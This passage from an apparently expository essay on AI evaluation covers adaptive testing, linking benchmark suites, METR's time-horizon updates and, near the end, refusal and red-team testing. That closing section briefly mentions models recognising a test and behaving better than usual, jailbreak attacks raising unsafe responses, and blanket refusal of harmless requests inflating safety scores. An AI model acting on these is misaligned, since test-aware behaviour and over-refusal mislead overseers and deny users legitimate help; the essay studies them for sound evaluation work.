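| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 1.03 |
| 300 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

Adaptive testing with several abilities was clearly better than the other methods in the table. With one ability, it was worse than random sampling at 50 questions and no better at 100. At 50 questions, the program had to predict 469 unseen results from a single number, and the questions it had chosen gave little information about whether the agent had improved at some kinds of question and got worse at others. Caching did worst at similar numbers of questions. It was off by 1.54 points after running 69% of them, while even the one-ability adaptive test was off by 0.60 points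 after 67%.

Hofmann and colleagues, by contrast, found that allowing several abilities within a benchmark did not consistently improve fit. One possible reason for the difference is that versions of one agent differ in more specific ways than models in general do. Another is that the 519 questions covered a wider mix of skills. An evaluator should probably test both single-ability and multi-ability statistical models on past data before trusting either.

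The team nevertheless deployed fixed subsets of 100, 200, 300 and 400 questions. At 100 questions, the best adaptive test was more accurate by 0.68 points, or between three and four questions out of 519. To use it, the team would have had to build a system that waits for each answer, updates its estimate of the agent's abilities and then sends the next question, whereas its existing system ran questions in parallel. If each question took two minutes, running 100 in sequence would take longer than the three hours the full benchmark took.

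Fixed subsets also let developers see which questions the old version passed and the new one fails, and they know the cost before they start. Some fixed subsets were nearly as accurate as adaptive tests. Another, chosen by grouping questions by their past results, had an error of 2.77 points at 50 questions, slightly lower than that of the best adaptive test.

The agent changed gradually during the study, so the results provide little evidence about a capability jump. When She and Lin calibrated the fixed subsets on 14 runs from a single day, the error at 200 questions was 1.41 points, almost the same as with all four weeks of data. They suggest this may be because the agent was mature and changed little from day to day. The subsets also worked fairly well on five other families of agents without recalibration, but She and Lin did not try adaptive testing on those. They recommend recalibrating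 after any major change to the agent and running the full benchmark from time to time.

The study also doesn't measure how often a partial test would have changed a release decision. An average error of two points is harmless when the pass rate is far from the threshold, but it could easily reverse the decision when the pass rate is one point away.

### Where the bank ends

An item bank also has a ceiling. Hofmann and colleagues point out that a model stronger than any used in the calibration quickly reaches the items that all of those models failed. The program then has no basis for choosing between these items, because they share one estimated difficulty.

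In *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 38 models with a secure bank of 2,815 Chinese medical exam questions. The questions were calibrated on more than 40,000 medical students and ranged in difficulty from -1.11 to 1.44. Models with an ability near 0 needed 23 questions to reach a standard error of about 0.3. The strongest model, OpenAI's o1, had an ability of about 2.3, above the difficulty of the hardest question, and needed 73 questions, of which it answered 90% correctly.

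The extra length is a useful warning that the tasks are too easy for the model. If the hardest tasks in the developer's bank have difficulty 3, a model at ability 6 would need about 450 of them to reach a standard error of 0.3. The test would reach its maximum length first, and the evaluators should then report only a lower limit on ability. If the test were fixed at 40 tasks, its length would not reveal the problem.

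Calibrating items on people, as Zheng and colleagues did, can extend a bank to items that models can't solve. But difficulty for people, like human completion time, is an imperfect guide to what is hard for AI systems.

Calibration errors do more damage in an adaptive test than in a fixed one. The program picks the items with the highest estimated discrimination, and those estimates are high partly by chance. It also uses few items, so one leaked hard task can noticeably raise the ability estimate and lead the program to choose items that are too hard for the model. ATLAS calibrated a science benchmark on models from before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones. The mean error in ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when the calibration and test models came from the same period. The increase is modest, but the later models were not necessarily much stronger.

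A developer may have no calibrated item bank for a new kind of threat. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) makes this point about new benchmarks and safety-critical tasks, where evaluators may need to cover everything anyway.

### Informative tasks and important ones

The program selects tasks only by how much they add to the ability estimate. Suppose the stolen-password tasks in the developer's bank have a discrimination of 1, while the others have 1.5. A password task gives at most 0.25 units of information, even when its difficulty perfectly matches the model's ability. Any of the other tasks gives more than that even if it is 1.25 units too easy or too hard, so the program might never select a password task. The ability estimate would be precise, but it would not show how well the model does on stolen-password tasks, which is what the decision-makers most want to know after the attack on the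 hospitals.

Hofmann and colleagues found a case in which combining benchmarks on one scale hid a decline. A model called Amber becomes less truthful during training, and its score falls on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common falsehoods. But when they put all six benchmarks on one scale, Amber's estimated ability rose, because the method in effect emphasised the TruthfulQA items that follow general ability. A safety evaluator could miss a growing risk in the same way, which is a strong reason to keep separate scales for properties that could move in opposite directions.

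Content quotas are a simple remedy. The evaluators decide in advance how many tasks must come from each topic, and the program picks the most informative task from the topic scheduled next. If the developer reserves eight of the 40 tasks for stolen passwords, the standard error for a well-matched test rises only from 0.21 to 0.22, which seems a small loss of precision for guaranteed coverage.

Quotas can also apply to difficulty. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) found that selecting software tasks only for how informative they are tends to favor very hard, similar tasks, which makes the full benchmark score harder to estimate. Its method therefore sets a separate quota for each difficulty level.

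Some items may be too important to leave to any selection rule. Zheng and colleagues warn that a model can answer complex medical questions correctly and still lack basic safety knowledge. They propose a compulsory core of safety items, some of which would stop the process if the model fails them. An adaptive test would otherwise skip these items for a strong model, because the model is expected to pass them and a pass would add little information.

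The evaluators can also mix in random tasks. If ten of the 40 tasks are drawn at random from the bank, the pass rate on those ten doesn't depend on the calibration. That rate is imprecise, with a standard error of up to 16 percentage points, but it can expose a serious error. If the ability estimate implies about eight passes and the model gets three, the calibration no longer fits or the model's abilities have an unusual pattern.

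A more complex version gives every task a known chance of selection and weights the results accordingly, so a task with a one-in-ten chance counts ten times as much as one certain to appear. In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 119 papers on cheaper evaluation and concluded that adaptive tests need some correction of this sort for their scores to represent the whole benchmark.

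### Different models, different items

Two models can take the same adaptive test and get few of the same tasks. With ATLAS on HellaSwag, two tests shared about 11% of their items, or four or five out of 41. Any comparison between the two models then depends on the calibration, and nobody can check it task by task, as She and Lin's colleagues wanted to do with versions of their agent. Ling and colleagues recommend logging each model's full path through the test, which at least lets others reproduce the result. A short set of tasks that every model takes would also allow some direct comparison.

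Although an overlap of 11% is small for comparison, it is large if the items need to stay secret. Two random draws of 41 items from a bank of 5,600 would share less than 1% of their items on average. An 11% overlap is what one would expect if the program drew evenly from about 360 items, so a leak of those items could do much more damage than the size of the bank suggests. The problem is worse if the program always picks the most informative item, as in Fluid Benchmarking, where every model gets the same first item.

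Exposure limits reduce this risk. Evaluators can cap the share of tests in which an item may appear, or have the program choose at random among the best few items, as ATLAS does. Exams for people have used such limits for decades, and *S2A3* (2026) proposes a newer method for high-stakes exams that also relies on chance. These limits lose some information because the program sometimes has to choose a less suitable item. The next-best item is usually almost as good in a large bank, but if the bank has only a few very hard tasks, a strict limit could exclude those needed to test a much stronger model.

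### Testing in blocks

The waiting time that deterred She and Lin's team would be worse for long agent tasks. Suppose each of the 40 cyber tasks takes three hours. The developer could run them all at once in three hours, but an adaptive test that waits for each result would take 120 hours, or five days. An outside evaluator with a week of access would have little time left for anything else.

The developer can instead adapt after each block of tasks. It starts with ten tasks spread over all four levels of difficulty, estimates the model's ability, chooses the next ten to match, and repeats this twice. The test then takes 12 hours. For a model at ability 3, the standard error would be roughly 0.24, against 0.23 for the fully adaptive test, so the developer keeps most of the gain in precision. The first block can be the same for every model, which provides the shared tasks for comparison. The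 quotas can apply to each later block.

Ndzomga avoids sequential testing and proposes running only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents passed. Across benchmarks, this cut the number of tasks by 44 to 70% and preserved the ranking of agents better than random subsets did. But the rule discards the tasks that almost no earlier agent could do, which are the ones a developer needs after a capability jump. Ndzomga therefore recommends returning to the full benchmark for major changes in capability. Testing in blocks handles a jump better, as long as the bank contains hard enough tasks.

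## Replacing items while keeping results comparable

Evaluators have to add harder tasks when a bank doesn't have enough of them, and remove tasks that leak or turn out to be broken. But results from a new suite can't be compared directly with earlier ones. If the January model solved 14 of the 40 old tasks and the September model solves 18 of 40 new ones, nobody can tell from the two totals whether the September model is better.

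Linking means placing results from different suites on one scale by means of shared items or shared models. Evaluators need it even if they use IRT, because they choose the zero and the unit of an IRT scale themselves. If they set the average ability of their calibration models to 0 in January, and do the same in September with a stronger group of models, 0 stands for a higher ability in September. They can convert a September value with

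ability on the old scale = A × (ability on the new scale) + B

where A corrects the unit and B corrects the zero. Difficulties convert in the same way. To estimate A and B, evaluators need something that they can assume has not changed between the two suites.

### Shared models and shared items

The developer can link the old and new scales by running its January model on the new tasks as soon as they are ready, because a model with fixed weights doesn't learn or forget between tests. Exam boards can seldom retest last year's candidates, who would also have changed in the meantime. Suppose the January model has an ability of -0.4 on the old scale and -1.2 on the new one. If the units are equal, the scales differ by 0.8. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.22, so the difference has one of about 0.31. Averaging the difference across five old models would reduce this to about 0.14.

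This method lets the developer replace every task at once, but it works badly if the new tasks are far too hard for the old models. If all 40 new tasks had a difficulty of 3 on the old scale, the January model would solve none of them about 78% of the time, and a link based on that result would be nearly useless. The developer needs either some new tasks of medium difficulty or some models of medium ability.

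The old models also have to stay available. A developer can keep the weights of its own models, but outside evaluators lose access when a company withdraws a model. They also need the old harness, or have to check that a new one doesn't change the results.

The alternative is to keep some anchor items, which evaluators leave unchanged across versions of a suite so that they can compare the scores. Suppose the developer keeps three old tasks and recalibrates them in September, along with the new tasks, on a new group of models.

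| Anchor | Difficulty on the old scale | Difficulty on the new scale | Difference | New difficulty if the third anchor leaks | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | -0.5 | -1.3 | 0.8 | -1.3 | 0.8 |
| Second | 0.4 | -0.4 | 0.8 | -0.4 | 0.8 |
| Third | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | -1.2 | 2.3 |
| Average | | | 0.8 | | 1.3 |

Without a leak, all three anchors look 0.8 easier on the new scale and the gaps between them are the same, so A is 1 and B is 0.8. A model at 2 on the new scale is at 2.8 on the old one.

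If the third task leaks and the new models have memorised it, its estimated difficulty is -1.2, and the average difference rises to 1.3. Every new model then looks 0.5 more able than it is, and every new task 0.5 harder. This error doesn't affect the ranking of the new models, but it distorts comparisons with January. For example, a model at -0.4 on the new scale is really at 0.4, below the developer's threshold of about 0.73, but the faulty link puts it above the threshold, at 0.9.

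The leak does more damage if the developer also estimates the unit. A common method sets A so that the anchors are equally spread out on both scales. The leak makes them look closer together on the new scale, so A becomes 1.63 and B becomes 1.91. A model at 2 is then placed at 5.2 instead of 2.8. The effect of an error in A grows with distance from the anchors, so it is largest for the strongest models.

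### Robust linking and its limits

The simplest protection is to take the median difference instead of the average. The median of 0.8, 0.8 and 2.3 is 0.8, so the leaked anchor has no effect. More elaborate robust methods compare the anchors' whole curves, but they also limit the influence of any item that disagrees with the rest.

Evaluators can also drop suspect anchors. They fit a provisional link, remove the anchors it fits badly, and fit again. In the example, the provisional shift of 1.3 is 0.5 too large for the first two anchors and 1.0 too small for the third. Removing the third brings the estimate back to 0.8.

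Both remedies assume that most anchors are sound. If the first and third tasks leak and both differences become 2.3, the median is also 2.3, and the procedure for dropping anchors would remove the second task, the only sound one. If all three leak to the same degree, they all give the same difference, and comparing them with each other could not distinguish the leak from a difference between the scales.

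Rerunning old models can help reveal a leak, because a model trained before the leak would fail the anchors more often than its results on the new tasks predict. The developer should therefore keep some anchors and also rerun some old models. If a leak spoils the comparison based on anchors, that comparison will usually disagree with the one based on old models.

An anchor can also stand out because models have improved more on its topic than on others. If new models have become much better at exploiting websites, an anchor on that topic will look easier than the other anchors even if nobody has leaked it. Dropping it would leave out part of the progress the developer wants to measure. The anchors should therefore cover the same topics as the whole suite, and evaluators should look for evidence of a leak, such as a published solution, before they treat an unusual anchor as faulty.

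Three anchors are too few in practice. With 30 calibration models, the difficulty of a well-matched task has a standard error of at least 0.29. If the January and September groups have no models in common, the estimated shift has a standard error of at least 0.24 with three such anchors and at least 0.12 with twelve. This error is the same for every model in the new calibration, so testing more models on the new scale doesn't average it out. The error also accumulates across replacements of the suite. If each new suite is linked only to the one before, an error of 0.12 per link becomes about 0.24 after four replacements.

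### METR's change of suite in January 2026

METR's time horizons express ability as the time people need for a task, so two suites should in principle give comparable results without any anchors. This assumes that tasks of a given length are about as hard for AI systems in one suite as in the other.

In January 2026, METR replaced its first suite with Time Horizon 1.1, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15, changed the definition or human time of 53, and left 102 unchanged. The removed and modified tasks generally had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let a model score without doing the work.

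METR mainly wanted more precision for strong models. It increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had human completion times for only five of the 31 long tasks, compared with six of the original 14, and used estimates for the rest, so the upper end of the new suite's scale depends more on judgement.

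METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had tested on the first suite. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to their harness, and some had been too weak at release to affect the trend. METR had tested two of the 14, a version of GPT-4 and o1-preview, on the new tasks before their developer withdrew them. Results for seven of the 14 show how much difference the new suite made.

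| Model | Horizon on the first suite, minutes | Horizon on the new suite, minutes | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | -35% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | -57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The models were the same in both columns. METR had also switched the software it used to run the tests, but it checked the effect separately. It ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software, and two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with the old software. On the new suite, three models had nearly the same horizons with either one. METR concluded that most of the changes came from the tasks and from random variation between runs.

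Weak models generally had shorter horizons on the new suite and strong models longer ones, which widened the gaps between them. A straight line through the seven models, with horizons measured in doublings, has a slope of about 1.26, so two models one doubling apart on the first suite are typically about 1.26 doublings apart on the new one.

This stretch also raised the estimated speed of progress. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, again a ratio of 1.26, so the yearly increase in horizons rose from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. This drop of about 20% in the doubling time is more than twice as large as the change in any of ErnestScribbler's analyses of the human times.

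In the update, METR revised its estimate of how fast models had been improving all along. A reader who compared an old report with a new one could mistake this revision for a recent acceleration. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a commentary on LessWrong, called the estimates of faster progress the most relevant news in the update for people who follow AI, which may be fair if the new suite measures progress better, as METR believes.

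METR's estimate for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days. This offers only limited reassurance, because the new trend still used results from the first suite for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, without correcting for the difference between the two suites.

METR also pointed out that the new doubling time since 2023 lies within the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. But that interval describes how much the estimate might vary with a completely new set of tasks. The two suites share many tasks, so a change of this size is more surprising than the interval suggests.

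### A pool without a fixed rule for selection

METR explains that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it calls a natural consequence of updating the pool "without having a rigid selection criteria". The added tasks came from an existing collection but passed quality checks only after METR wrote the original paper. Tasks that take longer to pass may differ from the others, perhaps because their scoring is more complicated.

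Nothing suggests that METR chose tasks to get a faster trend, and it published the data for both suites. But a developer that updated its safety suite this informally could make its models look weaker or stronger without altering any results. An outsider would see only that some tasks had passed quality checks and others had not.

A stricter rule would fix the share of tasks from each topic and length range, and how evaluators draw them from the candidates. METR could then have added 73 tasks while keeping the mix of topics within each length range roughly the same. But fixed shares would also have prevented METR from increasing the proportion of long tasks, which it had good reason to do because the first suite contained few. The rule should therefore keep the mix stable within each length range but let evaluators extend the top range.

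The 102 unchanged tasks could provide a second link between the suites. Evaluators could use them as anchors in an IRT model to put the results of both suites on one scale, then compare this link with the one through human time. The two kinds of scale agreed closely on the new suite, where Nguyen and Fithian's rescaled IRT estimates of AI systems' abilities were almost identical to METR's horizons on the logarithmic scale (R² = 0.996).

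Changing the analysis can also make new results incomparable with old ones. METR's original fitting method included a term that made all the success curves too shallow. When METR removed it in March 2026, the time horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, and those of earlier models changed less, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). This is much easier to repair than a change of tasks, because evaluators who kept the individual results can reanalyse them with the new formula, even for models that no longer exist.

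### METR's update of November 2026

On 8 May 2026, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 suite. METR needed to write harder tasks and also find out how long people would take to do them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours of specialist time and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

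On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published results on new, harder tasks. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and horizons doubled about every 3.6 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the additions as far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and says difficulty was still based on how long human testers took.

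A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days. On Time Horizon 1.1, METR had estimated 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Someone could therefore present the November figure as a speed-up or a slowdown, depending on which earlier estimate they compared it with. Neither comparison is reliable, because the tasks, the models and the period all differ.

The same problem affects forecasts. In March, Cotra guessed that AI agents would have horizons of over 100 hours by the end of 2026 on the sorts of software tasks in METR's suite. Cotra also expected that METR might struggle to create tasks "from a similar distribution" that could measure this. METR's November measurement of 27 hours is far below that guess and much closer to the 24 hours that Cotra had forecast in January. But the guess was about tasks like the old ones, and METR used a different set in November.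 If the new tasks are harder for AI systems than old ones of the same length, both the guess and the measurement could be right.

Running the same models on both suites would help settle this, but only for models that the old suite can still measure. For horizons above 16 hours, evaluators would have to assume that the relation they found among weaker models still holds.

Human time is also becoming less useful as a common scale. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. If people fail a task that a model completes, human completion times can't show how hard it is. The November update also models a capability index called MCI. An index based on IRT can in principle include tasks that nobody has timed, but only by linking them to other tasks through models that attempted both.

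Work that requires judgement is even harder to measure. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers scored them. Newsroom America reports that none of the designs was useful to METR's staff. In another test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If METR repeats the first test with later models, it will have to apply the same standard of usefulness, although its researchers will probably expect more as models improve. They could guard against this by rescoring some old designs alongside the new ones.

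### Recalibrating a bank that never stops changing

METR replaces its suite in large steps, but some testing organisations change their items continuously. The Duolingo English Test, an adaptive language exam, uses tens of thousands of items each quarter, and its developers keep adding items written by software. Reanalysing the whole history after every update takes a lot of computation and can need more memory than is available.

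Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, propose calibrating each quarter separately and then combining the results. The method has three main steps:

1. A program calibrates the items using only that quarter's responses. It begins with a prediction of each item's difficulty from features of its content, which matters most for items that few people have taken.
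2. It links the quarter to a reference quarter through anchors. It gives more weight to anchors with more responses, limits the influence of those that disagree, and discards the tenth that fit worst, repeating this up to five times. It estimates the link 200 times from different plausible values of the item properties, so that uncertainty about the link carries over to the final results.
3. It combines the quarterly estimates of each item, giving more weight to the precise ones. It then removes the extra copies of the initial prediction, because each quarter's estimate already contains one.

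The last correction matters most for rarely used items. Precision is one over the squared standard error. Suppose an item has a precision of 1.5 in each of four quarters, with 1 coming from the initial prediction and 0.5 from responses. Adding the four quarters gives a precision of 6 and a standard error of 0.41, but this counts the prediction four times. Counting it once gives a precision of 3 and a standard error of 0.58. For an item with a precision of 5 in each quarter, 1 of which comes from the prediction, the correction only raises the standard error from 0.22 to 0.24.

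Jewsbury and colleagues tested the method on four quarters of data, each with hundreds of thousands of test-takers, and compared it with a single analysis of all the data. The difficulty estimates from the two analyses correlated at 0.998, and their estimates of average ability in each quarter differed by at most 0.08 units. The method's uncertainties for difficulty were about 6 to 9% too small, and the shortfall was largest for items with the fewest responses.

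This shows that the less demanding method reproduces the full analysis, but not that the full analysis is right. If most anchors leaked in the same quarter, the leak could look like an improvement in ability under both methods. The method needs the anchors to stay constant only as a group, so individual items may drift as long as their changes roughly cancel or don't distort the robust link.

AI evaluators would also have trouble meeting its condition that each quarter has different test-takers. Rerunning old models deliberately creates overlap, which would count some evidence more than once. Evaluators could use the reruns to estimate the link but leave them out when combining the item estimates. Alternatively, they could analyse all the data together, which is still feasible with a few hundred models.

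The small number of models is a bigger obstacle. When responses add too little to the initial prediction, the method uses the prediction alone. An evaluator with 30 new models per quarter would probably have to rely on the prediction for many items. The difficulty estimates for those items would then depend mostly on their text, which is a poor guide for new types of task. The linking and the search for suspect anchors seem more useful for AI testing than the complete procedure.

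### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, places about 40 benchmarks on one scale. It applies the two-parameter IRT formula to whole benchmarks, so each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and each model has a capability. The formula then gives a model's expected score on a benchmark instead of its chance of passing an item.

Models tested on several benchmarks provide the links between them. Suppose an old benchmark has a difficulty of 0, a new one has an unknown difficulty, and both have a slope of 1. A model that scores 90% on the old benchmark has a capability of about 2.2. If it scores 30% on the new one, the new benchmark's difficulty is about 3.0. Another model that scores 60% on the new benchmark then has a capability of about 3.4, even though it was never tested on the old one.

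This is convenient when old benchmarks reach their ceiling, because a new one can replace them without anyone rerunning every model. Nguyen and Fithian point out that it is possible because the index doesn't tie capability to an outside measure such as human time. That also makes its units harder to interpret. A horizon of five hours has a meaning outside METR's suite, whereas a capability of 3.4 is meaningful only relative to other models and benchmarks.

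It also requires the shared models and benchmarks to stay the same. If the first model scored 90% partly through memorisation and would otherwise have scored 80%, its capability is 1.4 instead of 2.2. The new benchmark's estimated difficulty is then 0.8 too high, and so is the estimated capability of every later model that depends on this link. One such error matters less when there are many shared models and benchmarks, but the extra data won't remove the error if most models have memorised the same old benchmark.

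Links between benchmarks are particularly unreliable when scores are near the ceiling. Going from 98% to 99% corresponds to 0.7 units of capability, about the same as going from 50% to 67%. A few errors in the answer key could therefore change the link between a saturated benchmark and its successor. Evaluators also have to treat a model with a new harness as a separate system, or they will mistake better software for an easier benchmark.

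If a new generation of models improves much more at coding than at everything else, its position on the index also depends on how many coding benchmarks the index includes and which ones its developer reported. An index of cyber tasks alone would be more useful for the developer's release rule than a general one.

Even a perfect link wouldn't show that equal steps on the scale are equally important. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* that benchmark scores may only put models in order, without showing how much better one is than another. A small rise in score could correspond to a large increase in real capability, or the reverse. The developer can still use a linked scale to tell whether the September model is above a threshold set in January, because that requires only the order. But it can't conclude that a two-unit rise increases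 the risk twice as much as a one-unit rise.

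## Refusal tests and red-team suites

The developer's 40 cyber tasks measure whether the model can break into a network. The developer also has to find out whether the model would do it for a criminal, who might ask directly or use an attack to get past the safeguards. It tests this with harmful requests and attack prompts, and the model passes by refusing.

Evaluators can estimate the difficulty and discrimination of refusal and red-team items as they do for cyber tasks, but the results are harder to interpret. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Attackers adapt when defences improve, so old attacks become too easy to resist. The model may recognise the test and behave better than usual. A single serious failure, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, can also matter more than a high average.

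### What counts as a pass

A program can easily check whether a model has found a piece of hidden text, but refusals are harder to grade. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) graded responses to several thousand mostly harmless prompts in two ways, by searching for standard refusal phrases and by judging the whole response. GPT-5 mini's refusal rate was 32.8% with the phrase search and 20.9% with the judge, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Claude Opus 5, which tends to refuse in a conversational way, the rates were 7.0% and 11.5%. GPT-5 mini therefore appears nearly five times as likely to refuse as Opus 5 with the phrase search, but less than twice as likely with the judge.

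A refusal rate can also combine the effects of three safeguards: a filter that blocks the request, the model's own refusal, and a filter that blocks the answer. If the developer improves a filter between January and September, the rate can rise even if the model has become more willing to help. Evaluators should record which safeguard stopped each request, if they have enough access.

Sometimes a model passes a safety test only because it lacks the knowledge to do harm. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, analysed six safety benchmarks, including WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons. On WMDP-Bio, a wrong answer counts as safe, so a jump in capability would lower a model's safety score without any change in its willingness to help.

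### Three traits in eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks containing 5,255 items. Most items are harmful requests, but the suite also tests truthfulness and whether models answer harmless requests that sound dangerous. The researchers removed items without usable answers and items on which every model got the same result, which left 5,067. They then estimated each model's ability on each benchmark and used the 134 models with complete scores to look for a few underlying traits that could explain those abilities.

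One trait explained less than half of the variation between models, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. The researchers call the three traits refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.89. Both correlated negatively, between -0.67 and -0.77, with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests. A developer could raise its average on a suite with many harmful requests by making its model refuse more requests of all kinds.

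Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score before averaging makes the total more coherent. With 25 random items, the reversal raised the correlation with the full ranking from 0.65 to 0.82, a larger gain than any tested selection method gave. But the reversed score rewards models for refusing harmless requests, so the total measures strictness and shouldn't be called safety. It is better to report refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately.

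*SSP-Bench* (2026) compared the rankings of 24 models on fixed safety tests with their rankings on newly generated adversarial prompts. When the fixed-test total mixed different kinds of safety test, its rank correlation with the new prompts was -0.016, which is practically zero. The correlation rose to 0.670 when the total included only refusal tests. Much of the disagreement therefore came from mixing different traits, and less from the age of the prompts.

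The number of traits is less certain than the conflict between them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues regard at least two as well established, and the third as additional structure that some of their criteria support. The two benchmarks that define contextual harm, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, are also the only two in the suite graded by string matching. String matching can misread refusals, so the third trait may partly reflect the grading method.

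### Short tests of refusal

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a fixed 25-item test for each trait. The three tests together contain under 2% of the suite. The researchers chose the items using three quarters of the models and checked them on the rest, repeating this with 20 random splits.

| Trait | Error with 25 chosen items | Error with 25 random items | Rank correlation, chosen | Rank correlation, random |
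| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Careful selection cut the error by about a quarter for refusal strictness but made almost no difference for contextual harm. The researchers selected the items from the fit with a prior. On AdvBench and HarmBench, the sharpest items chosen this way kept at least twice the share of their discrimination in a second group of models as those chosen without a prior.

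Adaptive tests could be shorter still. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, about ten adaptively chosen items (1 to 3% of the full set) estimated the full score with 18 to 34% less error than ten random items, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.94 with the full ranking. The advantage over random selection shrank to between 4 and 21% at 25 items, and by 50 items random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

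Spagliardi and colleagues studied adaptive testing at about the same time, with fewer models and mostly existing results. They measured how many items Fluid Benchmarking needed to reach a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full benchmark on ten models left out of the calibration.

| Benchmark | Models | Items | Adaptive items needed | Rank correlation with as many random items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
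| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP-Bio | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.97 |

Both studies found that a few dozen items, and sometimes far fewer, can reproduce most safety rankings. They differ on HarmBench, where Spagliardi and colleagues found random selection just as good. Both results could be right, because the studies used different models and items, and Spagliardi and colleagues measured rankings, whereas the 18 to 34% advantage concerns errors in the score. On SafetyBench, about 556 random items were enough, while adaptive selection failed to reach 0.90 even with 3,000, probably because 19 calibration models were too few to estimate the properties of 11,435 items.

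Spagliardi and colleagues also argue that IRT can separate models near the ceiling. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models gave safe responses more than 95% of the time, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. I trust the order of these estimates more than the distances between them. A model that scores 99.9% on 1,000 items has failed one of them, so its position at the top of the scale depends heavily on a single response and on the prior.

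### Items that every model passes

Researchers who want to rank models have good reason to drop items that every model passes. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped them, as did Spagliardi and colleagues when building fixed subsets. But a safety evaluator also wants to know whether a new model has lost a protection that all earlier models had.

Suppose the developer has 500 harmful requests, and 20 of them ask for help with weapons that could kill thousands of people. The January model and every model before it refused all 20. The January model also refused 460 of the other 480 requests, so it scored 96%. The September model refuses 470 of the 480 but helps with four of the weapons requests. It scores 97.2%, so it looks safer by that score.

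A short test made up of the most informative items would contain none of the 20 weapons requests, because they have no Fisher information, based on the earlier results. The test would show the improvement on ordinary requests but miss all four failures. The calculation is correct for finding out which model refuses more, but the developer most needs to know whether the model will help with a massacre.

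The regression in the example is invented, but something similar can happen on a smaller scale. In *SSP-Bench*, the smallest Gemma 3 model handled 93.8% of new adversarial prompts safely, and the largest handled 85.5%. On the fixed tests, the two models differed by only 1.1 points.

Requests that every model refuses when asked plainly may still be worth testing under attack. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight systems on 264 harmful requests, first unchanged and then inside known attacks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.1% to 18.7%. Requests about weapons of mass harm rarely produced unsafe responses at first but had some of the largest increases under attack, which an evaluator who dropped them after the first round would have missed.

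Such guard items need their own reason for inclusion, because their statistics will never justify them. The developer could write down the reason beside each one, for example that the harm would be catastrophic or that an earlier version once failed the item. The developer should also leave guard items out of the average and decide in advance what to do if the model fails one.

Twenty guard items are enough to catch a large regression but not a rare one. If the new model helps with one in five weapons requests, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 99%. If it helps with one in a hundred, the chance is only 18%, and the developer would need about 300 independent requests to raise it to 95%. Fifteen versions of each request, with different wordings and attacks, would give 300 prompts, but these would be less informative than 300 unrelated requests because versions of one request tend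 to succeed or fail together.

With 300 responses, grading mistakes also become a problem. Maple and colleagues found that language models acting as judges tended to label safe responses as unsafe. If a judge did this to 1% of the responses, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail about three times. A person should therefore read every apparent failure before anyone acts on it.

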